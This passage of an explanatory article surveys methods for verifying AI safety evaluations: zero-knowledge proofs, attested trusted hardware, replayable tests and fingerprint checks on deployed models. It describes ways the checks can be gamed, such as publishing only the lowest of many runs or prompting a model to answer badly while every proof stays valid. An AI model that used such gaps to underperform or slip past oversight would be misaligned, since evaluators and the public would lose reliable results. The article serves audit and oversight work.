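The software can also contain mistakes. Claude helped write FlashProve, and because its choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. This is mainly a risk for the developer, because a bug there could leak the model's weights. Readers depend on the program that checks the proofs, and the team has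 written a slower second version of it in Lean for comparison. Anthropic presents the work as progress and describes the results as intermediate.

### How trusted hardware works

The hardware method relies on a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes this as an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data in memory and protects it even if an attacker controls the operating system. An evaluation could run as follows:

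1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads a model, asks the questions, grades the answers and outputs only the score. Both of them read the code.
2. The machine starts the program in the protected area. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed record is an attestation.
3. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then sends the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the questions.
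4. The program runs the test and releases a signed statement with the score and hashes of the weights and questions.

The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer can't train its next model on the questions because it never sees them. The program can run the model in its ordinary arithmetic and give it long texts.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype for safety benchmarks. A run on it cost 2.2 times as much as an unprotected run on CPUs and 21.7 times as much as one on GPUs. Most of the difference from GPUs comes from the choice of chip, since the two figures imply that an unprotected CPU run costs about ten times as much as a GPU run. Nvidia's newer GPUs have their own protected mode, which should avoid much of that cost.

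In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, in which neither side could see the other's secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. "Frontier-class" is a generous label for one of Google's cheapest models, but the pilot shows that a major developer will let outsiders test a proprietary model with prompts the developer cannot see.

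With this method, readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key or tampered with the machine. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 protects against, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. An AI developer that runs the test in its own data centre has the chips, engineers and time to attempt such an attack, so it would be safer to put the machine in someone else's building. The software around the chip can also fail. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the security firm's audit of WhatsApp's protected AI service found that an attacker could have read users' messages while the attestation still looked valid. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed the flaw.

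A simpler alternative is for an outside evaluator to go to the company, hash the weights and watch the test run. This takes very little work if readers trust the evaluator. Proofs and protected hardware are more valuable when there is no evaluator both sides trust, as between rival companies or governments. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from FAR.AI, suggests that governments and developers that agree to slow down might need technical evidence that the others are keeping to the agreement.

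### Tang's proposal for replayable tests

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, would combine several of these methods. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026), Tang objects that outsiders can't confirm that a developer used the testing tools it published or that a transcript is complete.

Tang compares AI models with software. If a program has a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, so matching hashes show that two copies have the same content. Tang notes that proprietary operating systems now come with a hash for each component. AI models have no such identifier, and the "Model 4.5" that customers use tomorrow may differ from today's.

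The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer puts a hash of each deployed snapshot in its model ID. It also runs the model in a deterministic mode, so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. It runs the tests for its system card in a trusted execution environment, which makes a permanent record of the full transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. It deposits an exact copy of the deployed model with a third party, on a schedule fixed in advance for making the copy public. Tang's example is to release it once public models are already ahead on every risk the developer tracks.

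After the release, anyone could check the copy against the hash and replay the transcripts. Until then, Tang suggests, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model gave particular answers.

The comparison with software holds only partly. Operating system users can hash the files on their own disks, but customers of an AI service never receive the model's files. Before the release, the hash in the model ID is therefore self-attestation unless the developer backs it with a proof or an attestation. Outsiders also can't rebuild a model from its source, because the training data and code are secret and training is very expensive.

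Outsiders will be able to replay a developer's tests once the model becomes public, but by then most customers will have moved on to newer models, so the replay will come too late to help them decide whether to use this one. But a developer that knows outsiders will eventually replay its tests has a good reason not to fake the transcripts now.

### What a valid proof establishes

Suppose the hypothetical developer publishes the fingerprint of the copy of the model it tested, hashes of the 100 questions and the answer key, and valid proofs for all 500 answers and their grading. The average score is 59.

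| Claim | Does the proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The model with this fingerprint gave the 500 answers | Yes |
| The questions were the ones the developer committed to | Yes |
| The answers average 59 under the committed answer key | Yes |
| The model is a helpful-only copy from three weeks before release | No, a fingerprint identifies the weights but not their history |
| The answer key is right and the questions measure a dangerous ability | No, someone has to read them |
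| Better prompts wouldn't have raised the score | No |
| The developer ran the test only five times | No |
| The model is below the biological threshold | No, that depends on the threshold and the committee's reasoning |

The proof shows most of what an auditor could have learned by watching the test, but very little about whether the test was a good one. The proof would still be valid if staff had put an instruction to answer badly before each question. Readers would find out only if the developer published the full prompts or let an evaluator read them.

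Extra runs are a serious gap in these proofs when the model picks its words partly at random. The five scores in the example have a standard deviation of about 3. If the developer ran the test 50 times and published only the five lowest scores, they would average about 54, and every proof would still be valid. Sable can prevent some of this, because its proofs cover the random choices and the person asking can help set the seed, the starting number for those choices. If an evaluator fixes five seeds in advance, the developer can't get a different result by running the same prompts again. The developer could still change a prompt slightly and rerun the test, so readers would also need a plan that the developer registered beforehand.

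### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

A customer could check whether they are using the tested model by asking the company for a proof of a reply. If that proof and the proof of the test score match the same fingerprint, the same weights produced the reply and the score. The company wouldn't have to prove every reply. With FlashProve's overhead, proving one in a thousand would add about 7 to 9% to its computing. The customer would have to choose which reply after receiving it, because otherwise the company could use the tested model only for the replies it expected to prove.

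Trusted hardware offers a similar check. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes services where the customer's software reads an attestation from the machine before sending a prompt. An auditor can compare the attestation with fingerprints of the published code, and public logs keep the records for later checks.

A third option takes less computation but is less exact. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) condenses some of the model's internal values into a short fingerprint of each reply, which can reveal unauthorised changes to the model. The checker needs a copy of the weights, so this method is better suited to an evaluator with access to them than to an ordinary customer.

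For the virology test, though, the two fingerprints should differ, because the developer tested a helpful-only copy instead of the product. The customer's check would fail even though the developer had followed good practice. To show that the two models are related, an evaluator would have to inspect the training records, or the developer would have to prove how it trained one from the other. FlashProve and Sable don't prove how a model was trained, only what a finished model does with a question.

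Updates also break the match, because even a tiny change to the weights gives a new fingerprint. Customers would learn that the model had changed, but not whether the change was as minor as fixing a typing error or as serious as removing the model's refusals. The developer could publish a dated list of versions and state which tests it had repeated for each, and an evaluator could check the changes between them.

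Safeguards are the hardest part to prove, because many of them aren't part of the weights. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos. If the weights are identical, a customer can't use a proof that covers only the weights to check whether the strong biology safeguards are on. Anthropic could also have supplied valid proofs of this kind for all 133 million contractor chats that it ran with its bioweapon filters off. Song mentions that customers also can't check the hidden prompt or the amount of reasoning today. Both can change a model's score.

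A developer could instead commit to the whole product, with separate hashes for the weights, the filters, the hidden prompt and the serving software, much like Tang's list of software components. Trusted hardware suits this better than zero-knowledge proofs, because the chip can hash whatever program it loads, whereas a proof would have to cover the filters' calculations too. But a company may need to change a filter within hours of learning about a new attack. Each change would produce a new set of hashes, for a combination that nobody had tested yet.
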